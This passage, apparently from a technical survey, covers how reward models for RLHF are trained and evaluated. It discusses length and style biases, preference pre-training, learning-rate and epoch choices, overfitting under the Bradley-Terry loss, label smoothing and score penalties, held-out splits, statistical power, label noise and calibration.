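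A model that always prefers the formatted version does not necessarily over-rely on lists. If a calibrated model has learned only that the version with a list is preferred 65.5% of the time, it will give the formatted version a 65.5% chance in every test pair, and so score it higher in all of them. The win rate doesn't measure the size of the score gap. Over-reliance would show up as a gap well above ln(0.655/0.345), or 0.64, for adding a list. This does not explain the results on jargon and vagueness, where the models often preferred the version that most people disliked.

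Response length still measurably influences reward model scores. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.37 between length and score on the benchmark RewardBench 2 for an 8-billion-parameter reward model from the Allen Institute for AI. A correction meant to reduce this correlation raised it to 0.44.

To show which preferences a reward model learns first, a study must repeat the same measurement at several checkpoints, and there is very little evidence of this kind. *WorldPM* provides some for length, using forum votes. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) also splits its test pairs by length, but only after training. For flattery, *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) covers 741 checkpoints from 30 families of training runs, including 504 checkpoints from pretraining, but these are language models that write answers,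 not reward models. No comparable series seems to exist for formatting or flattery in reward models, so the claim that reward models learn to prefer these before substance is still a conjecture.

### Real preference, skewed data or easy learning

A reward model may favour long answers because labellers like them, because long answers in the training data tend to be better in other ways, or because length is easier to learn than the qualities that go with it. The right remedy depends on which explanation is correct. If labellers want more detail, for example, removing the model's preference for length makes it worse.

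Showing people pairs of responses that differ in only one feature tests whether they like that feature. By this test, the preference for lists in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study is largely real, but the preference for vagueness is not. Preferences can also vary with the prompt. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work by Bu and colleagues in which balancing the data by length lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response.

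Retraining on length-balanced data tests whether the imbalance in the original data caused the length correlation. On StackExchange, balancing removed the correlation while accuracy stayed well above chance, which is good evidence that the imbalance caused it there. The WebGPT result is weaker evidence, because a model with 52.6% accuracy has learned almost nothing that could correlate with length. On RLCD, the correlation survived balancing, so something other than the number of pairs in which the longer response won must have sustained it. Harmlessness data again suggests that the labels affect the length preference, since a reward model that Singhal and colleagues trained on it slightly preferred shorter responses, probably because refusals are short.

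*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) changed the weight of each pair instead of removing any. The researchers trained a reward model from Gemma 2 9B on Skywork, after dropping 2,504 pairs that truncation had made identical. They then added small random changes to the trained model's parameters and recorded how the losses moved. If a training pair's loss tends to rise and fall with the loss on some test set, giving that pair more weight should lower the test loss. From these estimates they calculated a weight for each pair that would make the model do worse where style favours the right answer and better where style favours the wrong one. About 5% of the weights were negative, and they swapped the labels on those pairs.

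Retraining from the same backbone on reweighted training pairs raised accuracy from 42.4% to 56.6% on test pairs where style was misleading and lowered it from 87.6% to 73.6% where style helped, averaged over five seeds. The loss function and the texts were the same, so neither makes this much reliance on style inevitable. The same pair weights also worked on smaller and larger Gemma models and partly on a Llama model, which suggests that much of the cause lies in the data and some in the backbone. The reweighting changed nothing on code, where the original model was right only 52% of the time when the styles matched and so had learned little besides style for the new weights to strengthen.

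Christian and colleagues trained reward models from Llama and Gemma on the same labelled pairs, so the differences between the two models come from the backbone, not from the labellers or the data. The comparison can't show where a bias that both models share comes from, however, and most reward models seem to share a preference for longer responses.

If length is easy to learn, a model should overuse it early in training and less later, even on fixed data. Researchers can test this by measuring the score gained from extra length at every checkpoint and comparing it with the gain that the labels justify. *WorldPM* found that this overuse declined on forum votes. Nobody has published the same measurement for human labels within a first epoch.

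Training on ties, which are pairs of equally good responses, can directly reduce a reward model's use of style as a shortcut when the two responses differ in style. If each style wins half of these ties, training pulls the weight on style towards zero without changing the weight on correctness. Moya and colleagues found that ties suppress reliance on such features in direct preference optimisation. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) builds on this finding by selecting the most useful ties from a fixed pool.

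### Preference pre-training

Developers can also train the model on other preference data before the main preference data. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) added a stage called preference model pre-training between language model pretraining and reward training. It used millions of pairs from StackExchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, labeled using votes and edits that reverted vandalism. The models had between 13 million and 52 billion parameters.

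The models were then trained on small datasets: human comparisons of summaries, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage, and five sets of ethical judgements. With 500 pairs, the extra stage of training on forum data clearly improved average accuracy for models above about 1 billion parameters but did not help smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, the large models still gained, but less. The benefit thus comes mostly early in training, and it appeared even though the forum data had little in common with the later tasks.

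The form of the first-stage pairs mattered too. Askell and colleagues replaced each ranked pair with two new ones. The first contained the better text twice, tagged "good" and "bad", and the model had to score the "good" version higher. The second did the same with the worse text, but there the "bad" version had to score higher. Compared with training on ordinary ranked pairs, this raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points after 500 pairs of the later data and by 2 points after 5,000. They argue that ranked training teaches the model a detailed ordering of texts, which it must partly unlearn when the new task orders them differently. An experiment with synthetic data appeared to confirm this. Both texts in a tagged pair are also the same length, but a model can still use length to decide which tag fits.

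A reward model's head start can come partly from a shortcut, such as preferring human writing to machine writing. In another version, Askell and colleagues replaced the worse Reddit text in each pair with text written by a language model. This helped more on the passage endings and somewhat more on the summaries, and the team suspected the reason was that both contain machine-written text. All the wrong endings are machine-written, so a model that had learned only to prefer human writing would do well on them.

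## Choosing the learning rate and the number of epochs

Training a reward model means choosing a learning rate, whether to raise it gradually at the start, how to fill the batches and when to stop. These choices interact, so a second epoch can help at a low learning rate but hurt at a high one.

Published recipes differ widely. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a 72-billion-parameter reward model that Nvidia trained at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained 120 reward models while building a new benchmark, and varied both the learning rate and the number of epochs. In *Iterative Data Smoothing*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) studied why smaller reward models overfit. The table lists these alongside some of the runs from earlier sections.

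| Source | Model | Pairs and their labels | Learning rate | Batch | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | GPT-2, 774M | 60,000 human choices among four texts | 1.77 × 10⁻⁵ | 32 | 1 |
| Zhu and colleagues, 2024 | 125M to 3B | Conversations labelled by a 6B reward model | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 128 | Several, keeping the best checkpoint |
| *WorldPM*, 2025 | Qwen2.5, 1.5B to 72B | 15 million pairs from forum votes | Rises for a tenth of the run, then constant | About 10,000 | 1 |
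| Malik and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly 7B and 8B | 270,000 labelled by GPT-4o, 80,000 from Skywork, or both | 1 × 10⁻⁶, 3 × 10⁻⁶ or 2 × 10⁻⁵ | — | 1 to 3 |
| Wang and colleagues (Nvidia), 2025 | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 82,000, part human-labelled, part built to contain a bad answer | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 256 | 1 |
| Christian and colleagues, 2026 | Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, with LoRA | 77,000 from Skywork, human and machine labels | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 16 | 2 |

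### Learning rate and warm-up

Under Adam, one update moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at most, so the rate times the number of updates is a rough ceiling on how far any weight can move in a run. Nvidia's run had about 320 updates and a ceiling of 0.0006, while the ceiling for Ziegler and colleagues was about fifty times as high, at 0.033. Each weight can move less in a larger model because many more weights move together, so a rate that suited GPT-2 may be far too high for a model of 72 billion parameters.

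The most useful published test of the learning rate is the sweep by Malik and colleagues. They started from the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model, trained it on the 270,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4o, and tried three rates for one, two and three epochs. The scores below are averages over the six parts of RewardBench 2. In most parts, the model must pick the one good response out of four, so guessing gives 25%.

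| Learning rate | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.0 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 60.0 | 63.5 | 61.9 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 55.6 | 52.9 | 49.8 |

At the two lower learning rates, a second epoch added about 3 points and a third added nothing. At the highest rate, each extra epoch subtracted about 3 points.

All nine results fall on nearly the same curve when plotted against the learning rate multiplied by the number of epochs. With this product in units of 10⁻⁶, the score rises from 57.2 at 1 to 63.5 at 6, then drops to 61.9 at 9, 55.6 at 20 and 49.8 at 60. The two runs with a product of 3, one with three epochs at the lowest rate and the other with one epoch at the middle rate, both scored 60.0.

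This pattern suggests that the total amount of training mattered more than how often the model saw each pair. If so, one epoch at 6 × 10⁻⁶ should do about as well as two epochs at 3 × 10⁻⁶. The sweep doesn't include that run, and it jumps from 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁵, so the best rate for one epoch could lie anywhere in between. Small differences in score shouldn't count for much either, because two models in the study with the same listed settings scored 60.0 and 59.1.

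Warm-up means starting with a very low learning rate and raising it over the first updates. The *WorldPM* runs did this for the first tenth of training. Warm-up is used mainly because Adam's first steps can be several times too large, an effect that mostly fades within about twenty updates. In a run of 320 updates, warming up for the first tenth takes 32 updates, which is long enough to cover that period and reduces the weights' total movement by only about 5%. The direct evidence that warm-up helps comes from ordinary language models, and there seems to be no controlled test on reward models.

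### What goes into a batch

Averaging the gradient over more pairs reduces its noise, which falls with the square root of the batch size. With 82,000 pairs, going from batches of 64 to batches of 256 halves the noise but also cuts an epoch from about 1,280 updates to 320. A developer who raises the batch size and leaves the learning rate unchanged is therefore also training the model less in each epoch.

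When the same response occurs in several pairs, the way those pairs are divided into batches matters. Ouyang and colleagues' model overfit within one epoch when they shuffled all the pairs from their rankings together. In a ranking of nine responses, each response is in eight of the 36 pairs. After shuffling, those eight pairs are usually in eight different batches, so one epoch updates the model on the same text eight times.

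Repeating the same answers across training pairs gives the model an easy way to lower its training loss. If the first few updates teach it to give one answer a high score, it will rank that answer's remaining pairs correctly without having learned why the answer is good. This doesn't help on the held-out prompts, which have different answers. It also makes the training loss misleading, even on pairs that are new to the model, because they contain answers it has already trained on.

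Keeping all 36 pairs in one batch replaces the eight updates on each response with one. If all the scores start equal, this update pushes each response's score in proportion to its wins minus its losses within the ranking. That difference is +8 for the best of the nine responses, +6 for the next, 0 for the middle one and −8 for the worst. Grouping the pairs also takes less compute, because the network scores only nine texts instead of 72, two for each pair.

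Keeping all the pairs from a ranking in the same batch makes the batch less varied. A batch of 256 pairs from nine-way rankings covers only about seven prompts, so it is better to measure the size of such batches in prompts than in pairs. Aouad and colleagues used batches that covered only two prompts each, but no response appeared more than once in a batch.

The same problem can go unnoticed in any dataset converted from rankings into pairs. Counting how often each response occurs is a quick check. If the typical response occurs four times, the effect of one epoch of shuffled pairs on memorisation is closer to that of four epochs.

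### Where the one-epoch rule comes from

Ouyang and colleagues also found in 2022 that held-out loss could rise if training continued past the first epoch. Training for one epoch became standard practice, including for Bai and colleagues and the Llama 2 team.

Zhu and colleagues explain the rise using an example with three options. Option 1 has a true score of 1, and options 2 and 3 have true scores of 0. Labellers choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula, so they prefer option 1 to either of the others with probability 0.73. The dataset compares options 1 and 2 a thousand times, but options 1 and 3 only once.

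Option 1 wins about 731 of the thousand comparisons, so the best-fitting score gap is ln(731/269), or 1.0, which is correct. But options 1 and 3 are compared only once, and the label favours option 3 with probability 0.27. The pairwise loss on a single label always falls as the gap grows in the label's favour, so no finite gap minimises it. If the label favours option 3, full optimisation drives option 3's score infinitely far above option 1's, and a system that picks the highest-scoring option then picks option 3.

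It takes a long time to get there, which is why stopping early helps. Suppose each option has its own score, all scores start at zero, the single label is wrong, and plain gradient descent minimises the average loss. Training time is again the learning rate times the number of steps. The last column is the expected loss on new labels for options 1 and 3. (The times are approximate.)

| Training time | Gap, option 1 over 2 | Gap, option 1 over 3 | Expected loss, 1 against 3 |
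|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 6 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.61 |
| 600 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 2,400 | 1.0 | −1 | 1.04 |
| 100,000 | 1.0 | −5 | 3.66 |

By time 6, the model has nearly learned the score gap between options 1 and 2, which have been compared many times. Option 1's many wins over option 2 have also raised its score above option 3's, even though the only label for options 1 and 3 marks option 3 as better. That label is wrong, and it takes about a hundred times as much training for it to reverse the order.

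A correct label causes a milder version of the same problem. Training on it pushes the gap towards plus infinity, even though labellers would still choose option 3 about 27% of the time. At a gap of 5 in the right direction, the expected loss is 1.35, nearly twice the chance loss.

Zhu and colleagues use this example to prove that full optimisation can fail for any number of comparisons n above 500. For each such n, there is a three-option problem on which, with probability at least 0.09, the expected loss of the fitted scores exceeds that of the true scores by an arbitrarily large amount. Options 1 and 3 are compared in a fraction 1/n of cases, so exactly one such comparison occurs with probability at least 0.36. Its label is wrong with probability at least 0.26, and multiplying the two probabilities gives about 0.09. This bound is conservative because a single correct label also sends the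 expected loss to infinity, since new labels will sometimes disagree with it. The failure depends on the pair's share of the data shrinking as n grows. If that share is fixed, every pair eventually gets many labels and the fitted scores converge to the true ones.

They also calculate that after one gradient step from equal scores, the gap between two options is proportional to the difference in their net wins (wins minus losses). In the example with the wrong label, option 1 has 461 net wins, option 3 has 1 and option 2 has −462, so option 1 scores highest. An option with few comparisons can't score far from zero, which protects against lucky results. But net wins are a crude measure, since an option that wins 550 of 1,000 comparisons gets ten times the score of one that wins 10 out of 10.

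Real reward models don't learn each response's score separately, and most responses in a preference dataset occur only once or a few times. What a network learns from one pair carries over to others, which usually helps. With enough epochs, though, a large network can memorise individual labels, and each wrong label then behaves like the single comparison in the example.

### Changing the labels during training

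The method that gives *Iterative Data Smoothing* its name tries to allow more epochs by softening labels that the model finds implausible. Each pair has a label y, which starts at 1 for the observed preference. After each epoch, the algorithm moves the label towards the model's own prediction:

y ← (1 − β)y + βσ(d)

The next epoch trains on the new labels, with a loss of −y ln σ(d) − (1 − y) ln σ(−d). In the experiments with language models, β was 0.7.

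Suppose that after the first epoch the model gives the observed preference a probability of 0.4, perhaps because the label is wrong. The new label is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.58. The best gap for this pair is then ln(0.58/0.42), or 0.32, instead of infinity. If the model had given the preference a probability of 0.8, the new label would be 0.86 and the best gap would be 1.8. The new label therefore stays closer to the original when the rest of the data supports the original.

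In theory, β should be large enough that the labels of rarely compared pairs fade to 1/2 before their scores change much, and small enough that the scores of frequently compared pairs reach the right gap before their labels fade. Training still has to be stopped early. Zhu and colleagues prove that if the algorithm runs until nothing changes, all the scores become equal, which erases everything the model learned. A variant that weights each pair by the model's confidence can end at the true scores, but it did worse in preliminary experiments and also overfit.

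They tested the method on conversations from the dataset of Bai and colleagues. A 6-billion-parameter reward model supplied new labels, drawn at random from its Bradley-Terry probabilities, so the labels were noisy by design. Reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters trained with the ordinary loss began to overfit after one to two epochs. With changing labels, the held-out loss kept falling until it levelled off. When they used the reward models to train a small language model, the true score fell within a few thousand steps with the ordinary ones but kept rising with those trained on changing labels.

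Part of the smooth curve may come from early stopping, since the researchers found it helpful to go back to the best checkpoint at the end of every epoch. Another possible explanation, which is simpler, is that updating the labels acts like lowering the learning rate. Each update shrinks the difference between the label and the prediction to exactly 1 − β times what it was, for every pair, so with β = 0.7 and plain gradient descent, the second epoch begins as if the learning rate had dropped by 70%. Adam would cancel much of this effect. A fair test would compare the method with an ordinary run that lowers its learning rate after the first epoch.

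### Rising loss, steady accuracy

A rise in held-out loss doesn't always mean the model ranks responses worse. Once a model ranks every training pair correctly, it can keep lowering the training loss just by making all the gaps larger. If the backbone is fixed, the head's direction eventually settles, as described earlier. But Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) that the weights of such a linear model keep growing with the logarithm of the number of steps. The ranking therefore barely changes late in training, while the gaps continue to grow.

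On held-out pairs, the larger gaps add more loss when the model is wrong than they remove when it is right. A pair with a gap of −1 has a loss of 1.31, and one with a gap of −5 has a loss of 5.01. If a model multiplies all its gaps by five, a wrong pair that goes from −1 to −5 adds 3.69 to the total loss, while a correct pair that goes from 1 to 5 removes only 0.31. It takes twelve such correct pairs to offset one wrong pair, so the average loss rises unless accuracy is above about 92%. Human disagreement usually keeps accuracy well below that.

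The next table assumes a model that ranks every training pair and 75% of held-out pairs correctly, with gaps of the same size throughout.

| Size of gaps | Training loss | Held-out loss | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 75% |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.63 | 75% |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 75% |
| 5 | 0.01 | 1.26 | 75% |

A developer can find out which kind of overfitting has occurred by dividing all the scores by the constant that gives the lowest loss on held-out pairs. This does not change the ranking. If the loss returns to its earlier minimum, the scores had only grown too large. If it stays higher, the relative scores have become worse at predicting human preferences.

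In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, the reward model's accuracy on conversations fell noticeably with further epochs, but its accuracy on the summary comparisons from Stiennon and colleagues hardly dropped.

Oversized scores do no harm when they are used only to pick the best of several answers, because only the order matters. The scale also cancels in Nvidia's reinforcement learning method, which divides the scores of each group of answers by their standard deviation. But it does matter in methods that subtract a fixed penalty for departing from the original language model. If all the scores double and the penalty stays the same, the penalty has half as much influence.

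### Keeping the scores small

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, looked for the part of the network responsible for this growth. A score is the length of the head's weight vector times the length of the representation times the cosine of the angle between them. They trained Llama and Qwen models of different sizes and found that the head's length stayed close to its starting value of 1, while the distance between the chosen and rejected representations grew from epoch to epoch, as did its spread. The larger gaps therefore came from the backbone, which makes sense because Adam changes the head little at these learning rates.

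One proposed remedy adds a penalty to the pairwise loss. The penalty is the square of the average score of all chosen and rejected responses in a batch, multiplied by a small weight λ.

The penalty was tested on reward models trained on 51,200 pairs from UltraFeedback, labeled by a gold reward model called ArmoRM. The four test sets paired familiar or new prompts with responses from familiar or new language models. With the ordinary loss, the rank correlation with ArmoRM on new prompts was 0.705 for responses from familiar models and 0.587 for those from new ones. The penalty gave the best agreement with ArmoRM on all four test sets.

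The results were more mixed when the researchers tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, trained on Skywork, on RM-Bench. Style favours the wrong response in the benchmark's hard pairs and the right one in its easy pairs.

| Penalty weight λ | Hard pairs | Normal pairs | Easy pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.8 | 74.0 | 88.4 | 70.1 |
| 0.0001 | 47.9 | 74.3 | 87.4 | 69.9 |
| 0.001 | 52.1 | 73.5 | 85.0 | 70.2 |
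| 0.01 | 55.7 | 72.5 | 81.9 | 70.0 |

The penalty made the model rely less on style without making it more accurate overall. The model in the top row was an existing Skywork checkpoint, so its other settings may have differed. But the scores change steadily as λ increases, which suggests the penalty had a real effect.

Why it has this effect is less clear. Hong and colleagues give a gradient that is proportional to each response's own score, which would hold back extreme scores in particular. Differentiating their formula gives the average score of the batch instead, so every response gets the same push. A pair with scores of +100 and −100 adds nothing to the penalty. Averaged over random batches of B pairs, the penalty (before multiplying by λ) equals

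μ² + v/B

where μ is the average score over the whole dataset and v is the variance of the pairs' midpoints. It keeps the midpoints of different pairs from drifting apart, but puts no direct limit on the gap within a pair.

Their comparison with other losses also only partly supports the idea that growth in the scores is the problem. A hinge loss, which stops widening the gap between the chosen and rejected scores once it reaches a set size, sometimes beat the ordinary loss on responses from new models. A loss that encouraged growth by pushing chosen scores above zero and rejected scores below it did worse than the ordinary loss. But dividing each gap by the size of the two scores, which rules out growth altogether, did worse in every test.

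*BaseReward* (2025), which describes a reward model for images and text, tested a related penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair, with weights from 0 to 0.1. Its default recipe omits the penalty. That counts against treating such penalties as a standard part of training, though the loss, data and type of model all differ from those of Hong and colleagues.

Label smoothing limits the gaps more directly. With ε = 0.1, training stops widening a pair's gap at about 2.2. A held-out pair that the model ranks wrongly by that amount has a loss of 2.3 instead of 5 or more. If 70% of people prefer one response, smoothing lowers the ideal gap from 0.85 to 0.66, which raises the expected loss by only 0.004.

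The argument against it is that it treats every label as equally doubtful, including those that nobody would dispute. It also leaves the wrong labels in place, so a model trained for enough epochs will still memorise which response they prefer, though with a smaller gap between the two scores. Direct comparisons on reward models are scarce. The hinge loss results, which are the closest substitute in the evidence above, suggest that limiting the gap can help, but not reliably.

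### When a second epoch helps

The clearest difference between the runs that gained from a second epoch and those that didn't is the learning rate. In the sweep by Malik and colleagues, with the same model and data, a second epoch raised the score by 3.5 points at 3 × 10⁻⁶ and lowered it by 2.7 at 2 × 10⁻⁵. The gains at 3 × 10⁻⁶ were smaller with other data (1.1 points on the Skywork pairs) and with another backbone (0.3 points for a model that started from Qwen 2.5 7B). Both are about as large as the difference between two runs with the same settings.

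Wang and colleagues at Nvidia, however, got their best results from one epoch, even though they used a low learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ and tried training for longer. Their backbone was much larger, and a large model can memorise preference pairs more easily.

Label noise probably matters too, because a second pass over wrong labels helps the model memorise mistakes. The evidence fits this fairly well. Ouyang and colleagues used human labels, which contain a good deal of disagreement, and Zhu and colleagues sampled their labels from probabilities. Both saw overfitting soon after the first epoch. Gao and colleagues, whose gold model gave noise-free labels, trained for four epochs without changing the gold score. The largest gain came from pairs labelled by a single judge, GPT-4o.

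But these studies also differ in model size, learning rate and dataset size. The second epoch helped no more with the carefully curated Skywork pairs than with the GPT-4o pairs, which suggests that cleaner data does not always make repetition more useful. A better test would reverse a known share of the labels and compare one epoch with two. Malik and colleagues did reverse labels in the GPT-4o data to test robustness to label noise, but the resulting models they list scored poorly and were all trained for one epoch.

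Low-rank updates such as LoRA might make a second epoch safer because they leave fewer trainable parameters for memorising pairs. Christian and colleagues trained this way for two epochs but did not test whether the second improved accuracy.

Extra epochs may also matter less in use than on a benchmark. Malik and colleagues used several of their reward models to train a language model with the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO. The reward model trained for three epochs at the highest learning rate scored only 49.8 on the benchmark, yet the language model trained with it averaged 60.2 on the final tasks. Language models trained with other reward models from the same data averaged between 59.5 and 60.7. These averages are for the best checkpoint from several PPO settings, which may hide some of the damage from overtraining. When the reward models were used to pick the best of 16 answers,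 the overtrained one did worse, averaging 48.0 compared with 51.5 for the one trained for one epoch at the same rate.

### When to stop

The usual way to stop early is to save checkpoints, measure the loss on held-out pairs and keep the checkpoint with the lowest loss. Zhu and colleagues did this every 100 updates. A run of 320 updates would have only three checkpoints at that interval, so short runs need more frequent checks.

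Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss makes sense if the size of the scores matters. If only their order matters, this may end training too soon, because the gaps between scores can become too large and raise the loss while the ranking is still improving. Rescaling each checkpoint's scores before comparing losses avoids this.

If the learning rate falls to zero over two epochs, the checkpoint after the first epoch can perform worse than a finished one-epoch run would. It has trained at higher rates than that run would have, and its updates are still noisy. A fair comparison of one epoch with two therefore takes two separate runs, unless the learning rate is constant.

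Stopping early also has drawbacks. A model that has learned only the strongest features may rely on length more than the labels justify. Kumar and colleagues' theory also suggests that stopping early doesn't prevent damage to the backbone's representations.

Stopping training too early can also lead to the wrong choice between two models. At Nvidia, Wang and colleagues trained one reward model from the ordinary Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and another from the *WorldPM* model of the same size, which had already learned from 15 million preference pairs from forums. The *WorldPM* version was better early in training. With more training, the ordinary version caught up and finished slightly ahead on RewardBench, with 95.2% against 94.1%.

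## Testing the ranking on held-out pairs

Every choice in the last section, from the learning rate to the stopping point, depends on a score measured on held-out pairs. That score is too high if the held-out pairs are too similar to the training pairs, and with too few held-out pairs, it can't show which of two checkpoints is better.

### Splitting the data

The safest split is by prompt, with all the pairs from one prompt on the same side. Ouyang and colleagues describe the comparisons within a labelling task as very correlated, and a model can exploit that correlation if the data is split by pair. Suppose a labeller has ranked nine responses, and a developer puts 35 of the 36 pairs in the training set and the remaining one in the test set. A model that has only memorised how often each response won in training will rank the test pair correctly, unless the two responses were neighbours in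 the ranking, in which case their win counts are equal. Only 8 of the 36 pairs are neighbours, so memorisation alone scores 89% on average, with ties counted as half.

Splitting by prompt isn't enough if people send almost the same prompt twice. When Ouyang and colleagues tested their finished language models on customers' prompts, they used only prompts from customers who had contributed nothing to the training data. Public datasets often lack user names, so the alternative is to search the training and held-out data for long runs of shared words and remove the matches. Training data can also overlap with a public benchmark. Xie and colleagues explain that the Skywork pairs have a second version because the first overlapped with RewardBench.

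Developers also need a test set from outside the training distribution, because the reward model that scores higher on held-out pairs from the training distribution can score lower elsewhere. Razin and colleagues trained ordinary and implicit reward models from the same six language models, using UltraFeedback's AI-generated labels. On held-out UltraFeedback pairs, the ordinary models averaged 75.2% accuracy and the implicit ones 64.6%. On mathematics and code pairs, the ordinary models averaged 62.1% and the implicit ones 72.0%.

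### How small an improvement the test can detect

If a model ranks a share a of N independent pairs correctly, the standard error of that share is

√(a(1 − a) / N)

For 1,000 pairs and an accuracy of 70%, this is 1.4 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 67% to 73%.

The next table shows the smallest real improvement that the test has an 80% chance of detecting at the 5% significance level. This is about 2.8 standard errors. The last column assumes that both checkpoints score the same pairs and that exactly one of them is right on a tenth of those pairs. All figures are in percentage points.

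| Test pairs | Standard error at 70% accuracy | Smallest detectable rise above 50% | Smallest detectable difference between checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 2.9 | 8.9 | 5.6 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| 4,000 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.9 |

With 1,000 held-out pairs, early learning may go unnoticed until accuracy reaches about 54%. The average loss barely changes at this stage, and detecting the same improvement from it takes about four times as many pairs if the model is calibrated and equally confident on every pair.

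Comparing two checkpoints takes far fewer pairs when both are tested on the same ones, because the pairs on which they agree cancel out. In Stiennon and colleagues' experiments, doubling the human data raised accuracy by about 1.1 points. Detecting a gain of that size takes about 6,500 shared pairs, or two separate test sets of 27,000 pairs each.

These figures assume independent pairs. If m pairs share each prompt and their results have a correlation of ρ, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 36 pairs per ranking and a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 pairs give about as much precision as 220 independent ones. Calculating the accuracy for each prompt, and then the standard error across prompts, accounts for this correlation.

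Choosing the best of several models by their scores on a test set also makes the winner's score too high. If ten equally good models are tested on the same 1,000 pairs, and any two of them differ on a tenth of the pairs, the winner's score will be about 1.1 percentage points too high on average. The final score should therefore come from a third set that wasn't used to choose the model.

### How label noise caps accuracy

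Call a label right if it matches what most labellers would choose. If labels are right with probability q and the model with probability t, and their mistakes are independent, the model agrees with a label when both are right or both are wrong:

measured accuracy = qt + (1 − q)(1 − t)

With q = 0.75 and t = 0.90, the measured accuracy is 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70. A perfect model would score only 75%. The formula can also be written as

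measured accuracy − 0.5 = (2q − 1)(t − 0.5)

At q = 0.75, the factor 2q − 1 is one half, so label noise halves every measured improvement as well as lowering the score. Detecting an improvement half as large takes about four times as many pairs.

The highest accuracy a reward model can reach on held-out pairs is at least the rate at which labellers agree with each other, and it may be higher. For Ouyang and colleagues' labellers, the two extreme cases that bounded the loss floor put this cap at 73% if all the disagreement came from evenly split pairs, and at 84% if every pair was equally contentious. Their reward models scored 72.4%, so they may have been close to this cap or more than 11 points below it. Collecting several labels on each pair would narrow this range.

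The formula also fails if the model and the labellers make the same mistakes. If q = 0.75 and t = 0.90 as before, but the labels are wrong on every pair the model gets wrong, measured accuracy is 85% instead of 70%. A shared preference for longer answers would have this effect, and so would pairs that are hard for everyone. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites earlier research in which disagreement between annotators was often structured rather than random. It adds that one person's labels may also shift with their working conditions.

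One check for noisy test labels is to compare the combined label with the judgment of an annotator who didn't contribute to it. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) did this in an audit of HelpSteer3, a dataset with several annotators per pair, by withholding one annotator at a time. Reusing the annotations that had formed the combined label gave 100% agreement on pairs that weren't ties, which doesn't measure reliability.

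The other check is to relabel a sample of the model's mistakes. For *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025), doctoral students in computer science relabelled 50 RewardBench pairs from among the ones that ten leading models most often got wrong. Their majority vote agreed with the benchmark 98% of the time, so nearly all of these errors were the models' mistakes rather than wrong labels.

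### Calibration

To check whether a reward model is calibrated, a developer uses the score gap in each held-out pair to compute the probability that the labeller chose the higher-scoring response, then sorts the pairs into bins by that probability. In each bin, the average probability should equal the share of pairs in which the labeller chose that response. The expected calibration error is the average absolute difference between the two, weighted by the number of pairs in each bin. *RewardUQ* (2026) sets out this measure for preference models.

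Suppose a model gives the response it ranks higher an average probability of 0.60 on half the pairs and is right on 58% of them. On the other half, the average probability is 0.90 and the model is right on 74%. The gaps between probability and accuracy are 2 and 16 points, so the calibration error is their average, 9 points. Nearly all of it comes from overconfidence on the second half.

Small test sets exaggerate calibration error because chance differences in either direction add to it. With 1,000 pairs in ten equal bins, even a perfectly calibrated model with an accuracy of about 70% will show an error of 3 to 4 percentage points. Using five bins lowers this to about 2.6 points. A low error also doesn't mean that a model is useful, because an untrained model that gives every pair even odds is perfectly calibrated.

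The check also requires scores that can be read as log odds. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) tested the Bradley-Terry models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard and left out two models trained by quantile regression because their scores can't be read this way. It reports results for only the ten best-calibrated models, which makes the tested models look better calibrated than they are as a group.

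Accuracy and calibration can improve together. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports 69.6% accuracy and 26.7% calibration error for an untuned 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on RewardBench. The best trained version reached 90.9% accuracy and 5.2% calibration error. However, these models predict quality ratings, so the errors aren't directly comparable with those of a model trained on pairs.

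### When loss and accuracy disagree

Loss and accuracy can rank models in opposite orders, because loss also depends on calibration and on whether the model is more confident on the pairs it gets right. These three made-up models are an example.

| Model | Size of score gaps | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85 on every pair | 70% | 0.611 |
| B | 3 on every pair | 72% | 0.889 |
| C | 1.82 on half the pairs, almost 0 on the rest | 68% | 0.549 |

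Model B ranks the pairs most accurately but has the highest loss, because the gaps between its scores are far too large. Dividing its scores by 3.2 would lower the loss to 0.593. Model C has the lowest loss because it separates the easy pairs, of which it gets 86% right, from those on which it does no better than chance. B is the better choice for picking one of two answers, while C is more useful for deciding which pairs to send to a person.

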